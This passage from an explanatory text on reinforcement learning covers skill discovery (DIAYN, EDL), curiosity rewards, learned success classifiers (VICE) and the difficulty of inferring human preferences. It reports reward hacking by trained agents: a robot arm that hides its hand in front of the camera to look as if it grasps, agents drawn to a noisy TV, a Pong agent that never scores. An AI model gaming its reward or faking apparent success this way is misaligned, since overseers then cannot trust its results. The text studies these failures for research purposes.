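In 2018, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues made the idea work on more complex simulated bodies with a method called DIAYN, after the paper's title, *Diversity is All You Need*. Unlike VIC, DIAYN predicts the skill from every state rather than only the last, uses all skills equally often, and rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible.

The objective Eysenbach and colleagues start from is

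$$\mathcal{F}=I(S;Z)+H[A\mid S]-I(A;Z\mid S)$$

where S is a state, A an action and Z the skill. The term I(S;Z) is large when the state reveals the skill. H[A|S] is large when the skills, taken together, act in varied ways in the same state. The subtraction of I(A;Z|S) penalises skills that differ only in their actions. An onlooker can't see how hard a gripper squeezes a cup that doesn't move, so squeezing harder shouldn't count as another skill.

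The paper's equations are correct, but one sentence has I(A;Z) where it should have I(S;Z), the mutual information between skills and states. Implementing that sentence literally would reward skills for choosing different actions even if the actions changed nothing.

To get from this objective to something an agent can train on, write out both mutual informations as differences of entropies. I(S;Z) is H[Z] − H[Z|S], as in the four-room example, and

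$$I(A;Z\mid S)=H[A\mid S]-H[A\mid S,Z]$$

After substitution, H[A|S] appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

$$\mathcal{F}=H[Z]-H[Z\mid S]+H[A\mid S,Z]$$

H[Z] is largest when all skills are equally frequent, so DIAYN fixes a uniform distribution over them. Lowering H[Z|S] makes the skill easier to infer from the state. Raising H[A|S,Z] makes each skill's actions more random. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill that moves at random must stay far from the states other skills visit, or a stray step will make it look like one of them.

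### A discriminator in place of the true probabilities

H[Z|S] depends on p(z|s), the true probability that skill z is in use when the agent is in state s. Computing it exactly would mean summing over all states and skills. DIAYN uses a *discriminator* instead, a classifier q(z|s) that learns to name the skill from the state. This substitution gives a lower bound on the objective:

$$\mathcal{F}\;\ge\;H[A\mid S,Z]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)\big]$$

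The inequality holds because no predicted probabilities have a higher average logarithmic score than the true ones. Suppose there are two skills, and 80% of the visits to some state come from skill 1. If the discriminator assigns skill 1 a probability of 80% in that state, its average score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. The average would be −0.59 if it assigned 60%, and −0.64 if it assigned 95%.

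On average, a poor discriminator can only understate how distinguishable the skills are. This is unusual for a learned reward. A policy can exploit errors in a learned image reward, but the average reward of DIAYN's skills can't exceed the mutual information between skills and states. The specification risk lies almost entirely in the objective itself, because distinguishable skills may not be useful.

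Soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues use, already adds a bonus for random actions, so it takes care of H[A|S,Z]. They weight this bonus by a factor α of 0.1. What remains is the reward for each step:

$$r=\ln q(z\mid s)-\ln p(z)$$

With four equally frequent skills, p(z) is 0.25 and −ln p(z) is 1.39.

| Probability the discriminator gives to the skill in use | Reward |
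|---|---|
| 100% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 1.28 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 |
| 5% | −1.61 |

Moving from 90% to complete certainty adds only 0.11, so skills that are already easy to recognise have little reason to become more different.

The term ln p(z) is the same for every skill, but without it the reward would never be positive, because ln q is never above zero. At 90% confidence, an episode of 1,000 steps would total −105, and an agent that could end the episode early would do so. With the constant, the same episode totals 1,281, so the agent gains by staying alive. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant for this reason, and suggest removing it for tasks such as mountain car, in which a car has to get out of a valley as quickly as possible. The always-positive image reward of Edwards and colleagues gave an agent the same incentive to survive, but as an unwanted side effect.

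Eysenbach and colleagues set out the training loop as follows:

1. Pick a skill z at random and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Give the current state and z to the policy, which chooses an action.
3. Carry out the action and show the next state to the discriminator.
4. Compute the reward from the probability that the discriminator gives to z.
5. Adjust the policy to earn more of this reward, and adjust the discriminator to name z more accurately.

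At the start, the discriminator does no better than chance. If skill 1 happens to drift slightly to the left, the discriminator learns to associate the left with skill 1, and skill 1 then gets more reward for going further left. This change improves the objectives of both the policy and the discriminator, so training avoids much of the instability of methods in which two networks compete.

### The best skills on a grid

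Eysenbach and colleagues work out which skills the objective favours in a simple world, an N by N grid with four moves and two skills. One skill wanders over the top half of the grid and the other over the bottom half, so the square always identifies the skill. H[Z|S] is then 0 and H[Z] is ln 2, and no other pair of skills can do better on these two terms.

But many other pairs of skills do equally well, including a left-right split and two skills that each stay in a corner, like the agent in the four-room house that never leaves rooms A and B. The randomness term scores these pairs differently. A skill that roams freely can choose evenly among four moves, for an entropy of ln 4 (1.39), while one that has to stay in its corner square can use only the two moves that bump into a wall, for an entropy of ln 2 (0.69).

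Even the half-and-half split falls slightly short of the maximum, because a skill next to the dividing line must avoid the move that crosses it. The proof shows that the shortfall is at most ln 4/(2N) on an N-by-N grid, which is 0.07 for a 10-by-10 grid and 0.007 for a 100-by-100 grid. The paper's main text calls an even partition the unique optimum, but the appendix proves only that it is one of several optima without the randomness term and nearly optimal with it. The same argument implies that the objective favours short borders between skills, so the best place to divide two skills in a building is a doorway.

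The proof assumes that each skill has time to spread evenly over its territory, and it gives randomness its full weight. With the factor of 0.1 used in the experiments, the roaming skill's advantage over the one in the corner shrinks from 0.69 to 0.07. In a test with a point moving in a box, a small weight on randomness produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A larger weight spread the skills out, and a still larger one made them hard to tell apart. Poor coverage later became one of the main complaints about the method. The objective also does not favour states that teach the agent something. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state world in which every optimal set of DIAYN skills looks up a hidden fact about the world at most half the time.

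### What three simulated robots learned

The main experiments used three standard simulated robots: a flat two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. The policy and the discriminator both received the simulator's description of the state, which for the ant is a list of 111 numbers, rather than camera images.

Without any task reward, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn to walk in a straight line.

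Eysenbach and colleagues then scored every skill with the robots' usual task rewards, which training had never used. Hopper skills that stood or hopped for a whole episode earned at least 1,000, while standard algorithms trained directly on that reward reach 1,000 to 3,000. The ant's skills did worse. An untrained ant that does nothing earns nearly 1,000 because its task reward includes a bonus for surviving, and no learned skill beat that by running straight ahead.

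These figures support the claims that the skills are diverse and that they sometimes include a useful one. They are weaker evidence that the method solves tasks without a reward, because someone has to run every skill and use the task reward to find the good ones. The ant's results show that there may not be any good ones to find.

Different skills can share some of the same states. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. Every skill had to pass through the hallway, where the skills looked alike and the agent received little reward. The agent still learned to go through it because the skills could separate in the room and receive more reward there.

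### Why the skills are equally frequent

VIC can learn how often to use each skill, and Eysenbach and colleagues argue that this leads to collapse. In their derivation, the best frequency for a skill is proportional to the exponential of its average log-probability under the discriminator. If the discriminator consistently assigns one skill a probability of 90% and another 30%, the agent should use the first three times as often. The first skill then gets three times as much practice and becomes easier to recognise, while the second hardly improves. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for accumulating advantage.

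The researchers measured the collapse by the effective number of skills, e raised to the power H[Z], which is 50 when 50 skills are equally frequent. Learning the skills' frequencies reduced this number about tenfold. They tested this on the half-cheetah and two simpler tasks, pole balancing and mountain car, with three random starting points for each.

This is good evidence against learned frequencies but weaker evidence against VIC, because the comparison used DIAYN's own code with learned frequencies added, and Gregor and colleagues had kept the frequencies fixed in their 30-skill grid. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) compared VIC, DIAYN and a third method, VALOR, after rebuilding all three on the same learning algorithm. It cautions against treating its results as definitive, because no agreed score measures how diverse a set of behaviours is and the judgement is partly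 subjective. Diversity is the methods' aim, so any ranking of them is uncertain.

### Putting the skills to use

The simplest use of the learned skills is as a starting point for training on a task. For each of the three robots, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored best on the usual task and continued training it with the task reward. Averaged over five random seeds, it learned faster than a network with random initial weights. The comparison leaves out the steps spent learning the skills, so it doesn't show that DIAYN reduces the total amount of practice for a single task. Leaving them out is fair if practice is easy to get and only the reward is scarce, for instance because a person has to supply it, or if many later tasks use the same skills.

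Skills can also be combined by a second policy, the meta-controller, which chooses a skill, runs it for a fixed number of steps and then chooses again. In one task, the half-cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 centimetres high, placed three metres apart, with a new choice of skill every 10 steps. In another, the ant had to visit five waypoints in order around a square with four-metre sides, with a new choice every 100 steps. The ant earned one point per waypoint and nothing in between, so moving at random would almost never earn it a reward. Choosing among skills that already cover some distance makes it much more likely to reach the first waypoint by chance. On both tasks, the meta-controller did better than TRPO and soft actor-critic, two standard learning algorithms, and VIME, which rewards a single policy for exploring.

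The discriminator itself has a use in imitation. Given a recording of the states an expert passed through, with no record of the actions, the method picks the skill most likely to have produced them:

$$\hat z=\arg\max_z\prod_t q(z\mid s_t)$$

Because the probabilities are multiplied, one bad mismatch greatly lowers a skill's score. For a recording with three states, a skill with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.216, while one with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.081. The method therefore favours a skill that passes through all the states the expert did.

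On the half-cheetah, this worked for three of four behaviours. In videos from Eysenbach and colleagues, the robot copied an expert standing on its nose, standing upright and flipping onto its back, but failed to copy a handstand. The method chooses from skills already learned and doesn't train further, so it can't copy an expert when none of those skills is close to the expert's behaviour.

A larger test covered 600 imitation tasks on simpler control problems. DIAYN matched the expert more closely than versions of itself with less randomness, learned skill frequencies or only five skills. The discriminator's score also predicted how close the match would be, so a user could decline to run an imitation that looks unlikely to succeed. However, the "experts" were skills from another run of DIAYN, which makes them much easier to match than a person would be.

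### What counts as a difference

For the half-cheetah, skills that ran in place, flopped onto the nose or did backflips all earned about −100 on the usual task reward. DIAYN's own reward doesn't separate them from running forwards, because with 50 skills, any behaviour that the discriminator recognises with certainty earns ln 50, or 3.91, per step. Skills that differed much less could earn the same reward if the discriminator could still tell them apart. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that merely waves its arms in easily classified patterns.

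This is indifference in the sense introduced earlier, though some human preferences still enter through the simulator. The hopper benchmark's designers treated falling as a failure, so the episode ends when the hopper falls. DIAYN keeps this rule, and because every step in which the skill is recognisable earns a positive reward, a hopper that falls loses the reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode. The half-cheetah has no such rule and can lie on its back for 1,000 steps while still earning full reward.

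Earlier work had put the preference into the reward openly. Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, combined a bonus for distinguishable skills with a simple reward that a person designs with the later tasks roughly in mind. DIAYN drops that reward, but Eysenbach and colleagues offer another way to steer the result, which they call "DIAYN+prior". The discriminator no longer sees the full state s but only some function of it, f(s), that a person has chosen. The reward becomes

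$$r=\ln q(z\mid f(s))-\ln p(z)$$

For the waypoint task, f(s) was the ant's centre of mass. Two skills that differ only in how the ant holds its legs give the discriminator the same input, so skills can earn reward only by taking the ant to different places. With this change, the ant did better on the waypoint task than with plain DIAYN.

Eysenbach and colleagues say the improvement is unsurprising because the variant uses more supervision. The feature, the ant's centre of mass, was chosen with the knowledge that the later task would be navigation. An ant that had to learn to wave would need a different feature, and using the centre of mass would probably prevent it from learning. Cropping the images to the door in Sermanet, Xu and Levine's experiment also relied on knowledge of the task.

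A simulator can supply the centre of mass directly, but a robot that has only a camera would need another model to estimate it from images, which would introduce errors. Choosing a feature of this kind determines which differences earn reward without specifying which behaviours are acceptable.

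## Agents exploit rewards computed from images, 2017–2019

The robot that Sermanet, Xu and Levine trained to open a door stayed close to a movement that already worked one time in ten. From 2017, other researchers also used rewards based on images, but their agents started from random behaviour and practised for much longer. Some of these agents earned high rewards without doing the task.

### The hand in front of the camera

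Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's judgements of short videos. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network, the reward model, learns a reward that would explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips, it predicts

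$$P(\text{person prefers clip 1})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model gives two clips totals of 2 and 1, the person should prefer the first 73% of the time. The agent trains on the model's output while people keep comparing new clips of its behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's blog post on this work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers needed two hours to write a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flips were less elegant.

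The post also describes a failure in which a simulated robot was meant to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on a screen. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, attribute this to the judges having only one viewpoint. People preferred clips with the hand in front of the object because they looked like grasps. The reward model learned to score such clips highly, and training then made the behaviour more common, without the robot needing any intention to deceive.

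A flat image shows the direction of an object but not its distance. A hand 10 centimetres wide, half a metre from the camera, looks as wide as a 20-centimetre object a metre away. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the human judges to estimate depth. They didn't have to change the learning algorithm, because the error came from the judges being unable to tell depth from the original image.

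People did the judging here, but a learned model that receives only the same picture lacks the same information they did. It might learn to use cues that people overlook, such as a shadow or the apparent size of the hand, but only if its training labels are correct. The reward model in this experiment was trained on people's comparisons, so it learned their mistake.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This works for slips, which cancel out over many comparisons. But the grasping mistake went the same way every time, so more comparisons of the same kind would only have strengthened the reward model's tendency to treat a hidden object as held.

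### Surprise as a reward and the noisy TV

People can't misjudge success if nobody judges it. A curiosity reward, like the skill-discovery rewards of the same period, lets an agent practise without a definition of success. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for reaching images that they could not predict:

$$r_t=\lVert f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

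Here x_t is the current image and a_t is the action. The function φ turns the next image into an embedding, which the network f learns to predict. As f improves, familiar places become predictable and yield less reward, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new.

Agents trained with only a curiosity reward scored more points than random agents in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on the embedding. Burda and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agents to keep the test fair, noting that a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in some games, including Breakout. This strengthens the earlier doubt about Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi's Breakout agent, which received a positive image reward on every frame.

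Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a weakness, because some things stay unpredictable however long the agent watches them. Suppose a television shows one of two pictures at random, with embeddings 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so if the reward is the squared error, watching earns 0.25 per step forever, while the reward for looking at a blank wall falls to zero. More generally, if the reward is −ln of the probability that the agent's model gave to the next image, the average reward equals the image's entropy even when the model is perfect. The agent is then drawn to the most random thing it can find, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

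Burda and colleagues tested this in a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from its start. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, but with a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents with both rewards now learned drastically more slowly, although some did come to reach the goal consistently after a long time.

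One of the two embeddings in this test came from a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive images. Such an embedding can leave out a television that flickers on its own, because the flicker carries no information about the action. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that the remote control removes this protection, because the picture then depends on what the agent does. The same paper traces both the problem and the first proposed solution, a reward for *improvement* in prediction, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. An agent with this reward should stop seeking out random pictures, because its predictions of them cannot keep improving.

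*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared the plain surprise reward with the 1991 reward for improvement on a grid of 900 squares. Half of the squares showed something predictable, and the other half each showed 200 random binary digits, which leave an error of about 7.07 even after perfect training. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for surprise still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable squares, so it had learned almost nothing useful. The agent rewarded for improvement had an error of 2.94.

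*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies television-watching as reward hacking. Prediction error is meant to estimate how much an agent would learn by looking, but it stays high at the television even though there is nothing to learn. DIAYN's reward does not have this particular fault, because random pictures don't reveal which skill is in use, so the agent gets no reward for their randomness.

The problem also arises in environments to which no one has added a television. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden trained to play Pokémon Red, with a reward for every screen that did not closely match an earlier one. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and moving characters kept producing new combinations of pixels. Whidden solved this by requiring screens to differ more from earlier ones to earn the reward. The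 right threshold depends on which changes matter in the game, so a person again had to supply some knowledge of the task.

### Why a fixed success classifier fails

A classifier trained on images of success and failure is meant to measure success, unlike a curiosity reward. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the classifier's predicted probability of success.

In the version that Fu and colleagues tested, the failure images came from a policy that acted at random. On the door task, a random arm would rarely get near the door, so nearly all of these images would show the gripper far away. A classifier could separate successes from failures by checking whether the gripper was near the handle, without learning anything about the angle of the door. It would also do well on new images from the random policy. But once a policy trains on this reward, it moves the gripper to the handle and keeps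 it there with the door shut, a kind of failure that was missing from the classifier's training images.

Training an agent on a classifier's reward changes the images the classifier receives, shifting them towards those it misclassifies. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states that a fixed classifier avoids this problem only if the failure examples it was trained on cover every state the agent could reach. Nobody can collect such a set in advance for a robot with a camera.

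Christiano and colleagues found the same fault in a reward model that learned only from clips collected at the start of training. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, producing extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained agent loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained little information about scoring. In this test a program compared the clips using the true game score, so human error can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

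### VICE

Fu and colleagues' own method, variational inverse control with events or VICE, updates the classifier automatically. A person supplies only examples of success, and the agent's own experience supplies the failures. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a discriminator to separate this record from the success examples.
3. Improve the policy using a reward from the updated discriminator.

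If the policy finds a pose that is wrongly scored as a success, that pose soon dominates the agent's recorded behaviour. The discriminator then learns to give it a low score, and the policy has to try other poses.

The method treats every state that the agent reaches as a failure, including real successes. This lowers the probability of success that the discriminator gives to real successes, but they still rank above false ones. If the success examples and the agent's states are equal in number, the best possible discriminator gives each state a probability equal to its share of the examples divided by the sum of its shares in the two sets. A success state that makes up 2% of the examples and 0.5% of the agent's experience gets 80%, which falls to 50% once the agent also spends 2% of its time there. The probability for a false success that never appears among the examples falls towards zero.

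Fu and colleagues build the discriminator in a particular form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{p_\theta(s,a)}{p_\theta(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here p_θ is the learned part, which should be high for successes, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D reduces this to

$$r=\ln p_\theta(s,a)-\ln\pi(a\mid s)$$

The first term rewards apparent success. The second is larger for less likely actions, so on average it rewards randomness, as DIAYN's objective does.

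### Success at any time or at every time

A success probability for each moment does not settle what the agent should do over a whole attempt. VICE treats success as an event that may or may not happen at each step, and lets the user choose how often it should happen. The ALL query asks for the event at every step, which suits a task such as balancing. The ANY query asks for it at least once, which suits reaching a goal. (A third query, AT, asks for the event at one specified time.)

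For ALL, the rewards are logarithms of the step probabilities, so adding them up amounts to multiplying the probabilities. For ANY, the value Q of an attempt from step t onwards is

$$Q_t=\ln\big(p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{Q_{t+1}}\big)$$

Either the event happens now, with probability p_t, or it doesn't and may still happen later. The two queries can prefer different attempts, as in this example with three steps:

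| Attempt | Success probability at each step | ALL | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fairly near the goal | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Starts far away but ends at the goal | 0.1, 0.1, 0.95 | 0.0095 | 0.96 |

Fu and colleagues tested the difference between the ANY and ALL queries with hand-written probabilities. In one test, a simulated arm had to throw a block to a target. The average distance from the target was almost the same, at 0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL, but the closest approach was 0.25 for ANY and 0.36 for ALL. Their other test, on the half-cheetah, is hard to interpret because the closest distance printed for ALL (2.01) is larger than the average (1.33), which is impossible if both come from the same runs.

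ANY more accurately expresses the aim of reaching a goal than ALL does, but it makes classifier errors easier to exploit. If the classifier wrongly assigns a pose a success probability of 0.99 at just one moment, the whole attempt gets a value of at least 0.99. Under ALL, the agent would have to hold that pose for as long as possible to exploit the same error.

### What retraining achieved

The main experiments compared VICE with the fixed classifier and with a true success signal, which gave the agent a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 elsewhere. In Maze, a point had to navigate to a goal; in Ant, the four-legged robot had to crawl to a spot three metres away; and in Pusher, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal. Maze and Pusher used camera images, while Ant used joint angles and coordinates. The figures are average final distances from the goal over five trials, so lower is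 better.

| Task | Query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up about as far from the goal as it had started, or further away. VICE brought it to within about 60 centimetres of the goal. The improvement on Pusher is also clear, since results hardly varied between trials. On Maze, results varied so much that five trials give only weak evidence of a difference.

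VICE also outperformed training on the true success signal on Ant and Pusher, although that signal contained no errors. The discriminator's score tends to rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, so it gives useful feedback before the agent first enters the goal region. On Pusher, VICE did about as well as a hand-designed reward based on the true positions of the arm and the cylinder.

Retraining can remove a false success only if the discriminator can tell it from a real one. If a hand in front of an object produces the same picture as a successful grasp, the discriminator has to give both the same score. Retraining also can't add requirements that the examples don't show, so the reward still won't depend on them.

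The success examples also never change. If there are few of them, the discriminator can memorise incidental details and reject real successes that look slightly different. Fu and colleagues used 500 examples for Ant, 1,000 for Maze and 10,000 for Pusher. Singh and colleagues add that VICE needs millions of practice steps, which may be impractical on a real robot.

### Labels for the most promising states

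Singh and colleagues reduced both requirements by having a person label images during training. At regular intervals, their system picks one image from the robot's recent experience, and the person marks it as a success or failure.

The robot sees tens of thousands of images, so the choice of which to label matters. Singh and colleagues choose the image with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query. The common approach of choosing the image about which the classifier is least certain worked poorly. A policy is trained to maximise its score, so the errors it exploits are false positives, which occur only among high-scoring images. Most low-scoring images are obvious failures, and labelling them would waste a person's time.

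Singh and colleagues tried these queries with both an ordinary classifier and VICE. The ordinary classifier learns from both kinds of answer. VICE adds images marked as successes to its examples but ignores those marked as failures, because it already treats everything the robot does as a failure. Retraining is what corrects false successes in VICE. They also adapted VICE to learn from old experience as well as new, which greatly reduced the practice it needed.

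The tests used a real robot arm that received only 84-by-84-pixel colour images. Each task started with 80 images of successful outcomes. The percentages are success rates over ten trials after training.

| Task | Queries | Practice | Fixed classifier | VICE | Queries only | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 minutes | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
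| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed every time, and only the combination of VICE and queries succeeded on all three tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the mug, cloth or book was actually in place, so a high learned reward alone could not produce these figures. The ranking of VICE alone and queries alone is less certain, because both varied a great deal when Singh and colleagues repeated the training five times in simulation.

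The shelf had more than one free slot, and the robot usually put the book in the nearest one. With a single goal image, it would have had to use the slot in the picture. In the draping task, the researchers also tried a reward based only on the gripper's position. The gripper reached the right place, but the cloth did not end up over the box.

Labelling took little effort, since the person judged at most about one image in 250. But the queries do not solve the problem in the grasping example, because the person still judges success from the robot's own camera image. The person could label a convincing false success as positive, which would add it to the examples.

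### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In VICE and in Singh and colleagues' method, a person states which outcomes count as success. A robot that only watches people has to infer what counts as success from their behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. This set is large, which is the degeneracy problem described earlier. The analysis assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* and arrive at a harder problem.

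They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns that reward into actions. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together. If a video shows someone reaching for a door handle, missing it, trying again and opening the door, at least five explanations fit.

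| What the person wants | How the person acts on it | What a robot trained on that reward might do |
|---|---|---|
| An open door | Well, apart from one slip | Open the door |
| To be in the next room | Well, apart from one slip | Use another entrance |
| Exactly these movements, including the miss | Perfectly | Copy the miss |
| Nothing, since every outcome scores 0 | Makes these movements whatever the reward is | Anything |
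| A closed door | As badly as possible | Hold the door shut |

More footage could distinguish between the first two explanations, for instance by showing the person in a building with a second entrance. It can't rule out the last three, because each can be extended to match whatever the person does next. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any behaviour, given the right planner. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a robot adopts, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the greatest loss possible.

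Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward produces the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The third and fourth explanations in the table come very close to this minimum, since each needs only the behaviour and a line or two of code. For the third, the extra code is "give 1 for the action this person would take and 0 for any other".

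The sensible explanation is probably longer because it must specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants, and human errors follow detailed patterns. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planning would have to include such facts.

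This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments rather than a proof. Even if the shortest description of a person's behaviour is one in terms of wants and mistakes, the sensible explanation would only match the strange ones in length. The case of the person who wants a closed door does not depend on the conjecture, because it reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation, which adds almost nothing to the length of the program. All of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation the shortest.

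Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the hypothesis that the person wants the door closed.

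Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour can determine the reward, but their proof assumes that the demonstrator follows a known rule, choosing better actions more often. This assumption fixes the planner in advance, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann treat it as unknown, so the two results do not contradict each other.

The practical methods also make such assumptions. Sermanet, Xu and Levine assumed that people are more likely to produce sequences with a higher reward. VICE assumes that every example a person supplies is a success, so it doesn't need to model a demonstrator's planning. These assumptions make learning possible, but a wrong one can lead to a confident mistake, such as treating a miss that appears in every video as part of opening a door.

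## Limits of distinguishable skills and the objectives proposed instead, 2019–2026

DIAYN gives the same reward to any skill that its classifier recognises with certainty, whether the skill moves the agent across a field or only bends one leg. From 2020, several groups showed that agents often learn small movements like bending a leg. Many of the alternative objectives they proposed reward skills for being far apart, so someone has to decide how to measure the distance.

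### Small differences are enough

Some later versions of DIAYN replace the numbered list of skills with continuous codes, such as a pair of numbers. The discriminator then estimates the code from the state, and apart from a constant the reward is

$$r=-\tfrac12\lVert z-\mu(s)\rVert^2$$

where μ(s) is the estimate. Suppose z is a single number between −1 and 1, and the agent holds one knee at an angle of z degrees. The discriminator only has to read the angle to recover z exactly, so the agent earns the maximum reward without ever moving the knee more than two degrees. Walking z kilometres would earn no more.

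*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the fact that mutual information stays the same when the measurements are rescaled. Infinitely many sets of skills therefore score equally well. Training tends to find whichever set is easiest to learn, usually a set of poses.

They saw this happen on the simulated four-legged ant. When each skill's code was two numbers, DIAYN's skills were different postures held in place, and using five numbers did not help. In the original DIAYN experiments, which used a numbered list of skills, the ant walked along curves, so static poses are not inevitable, but the reward does not favour walking over them.

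### Familiar states pay more than new ones

Gregor and colleagues had already reported that VIC's reward discourages the exploration through which an agent might find larger differences. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calculates the size of this effect by working out the reward on a small grid, assuming N equally frequent skills and a discriminator that is perfect on every state the agent has visited. For two skills that both start from the central square, the reward is as follows.

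| Square | Probability given to the skill in use | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only this skill goes there | 100% | 0.69 |
| Both skills go there equally often | 50% | 0 |
| No skill has been there | 50% | 0 |

The last row assumes that the discriminator assigns equal probability to every skill when it has no data. With ten skills, the reward is up to 2.30 for a familiar square and still zero for a new one. If the discriminator also had a "none of these" answer for unfamiliar states, the reward for a new square would fall towards minus infinity. Once the discriminator has learned the new square, the reward there is at most what it was for the familiar one, so exploring brings no later gain either.

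In practice, discriminators are neural networks, which don't assign equal probability to every skill in unfamiliar states. In Campos and colleagues' mazes, the network extended the region it associated with each skill into areas that no skill had visited, so a new state could earn as much reward as a familiar one. The reward for a new state is therefore exactly zero only if equal probabilities are assumed, but skills have no incentive to explore either way.

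The effect was clear when Campos and colleagues trained ten skills in a maze with narrow passages, allowing 50 steps per attempt. Most skills ended up in different parts of the first room, and together they reached no further than a policy with random weights. In a corridor, moving the starting point from the centre to the left end produced completely different skills, although the agent could still reach every part of it.

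Their own method, EDL, keeps the mutual-information objective but separates exploration from skill learning:

1. Collect states from as much of the environment as possible.
2. Train an autoencoder that summarises each state by one of N codes, which divides the states into N regions.
3. Train the policy with a fixed reward, ln q(s|z), which is highest at the centre of the region for code z.

Because the policy no longer influences which states are used to define the skills, it cannot raise its reward by staying in familiar states. EDL's skills spread across a simple maze, whereas those learned by the earlier methods never reached its right-hand side.

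The difficulty moves to the first step, exploration. In the maze with narrow passages, the exploration algorithm failed, so the researchers used a program that could supply states from anywhere in the maze. The reward also measured distance in a straight line, even through walls, so policies got stuck until the researchers added a technique for escaping such traps. A target-image reward has the same fault in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's example, where the ball is just across the wall from its goal.

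### Equal scores and unequal coverage

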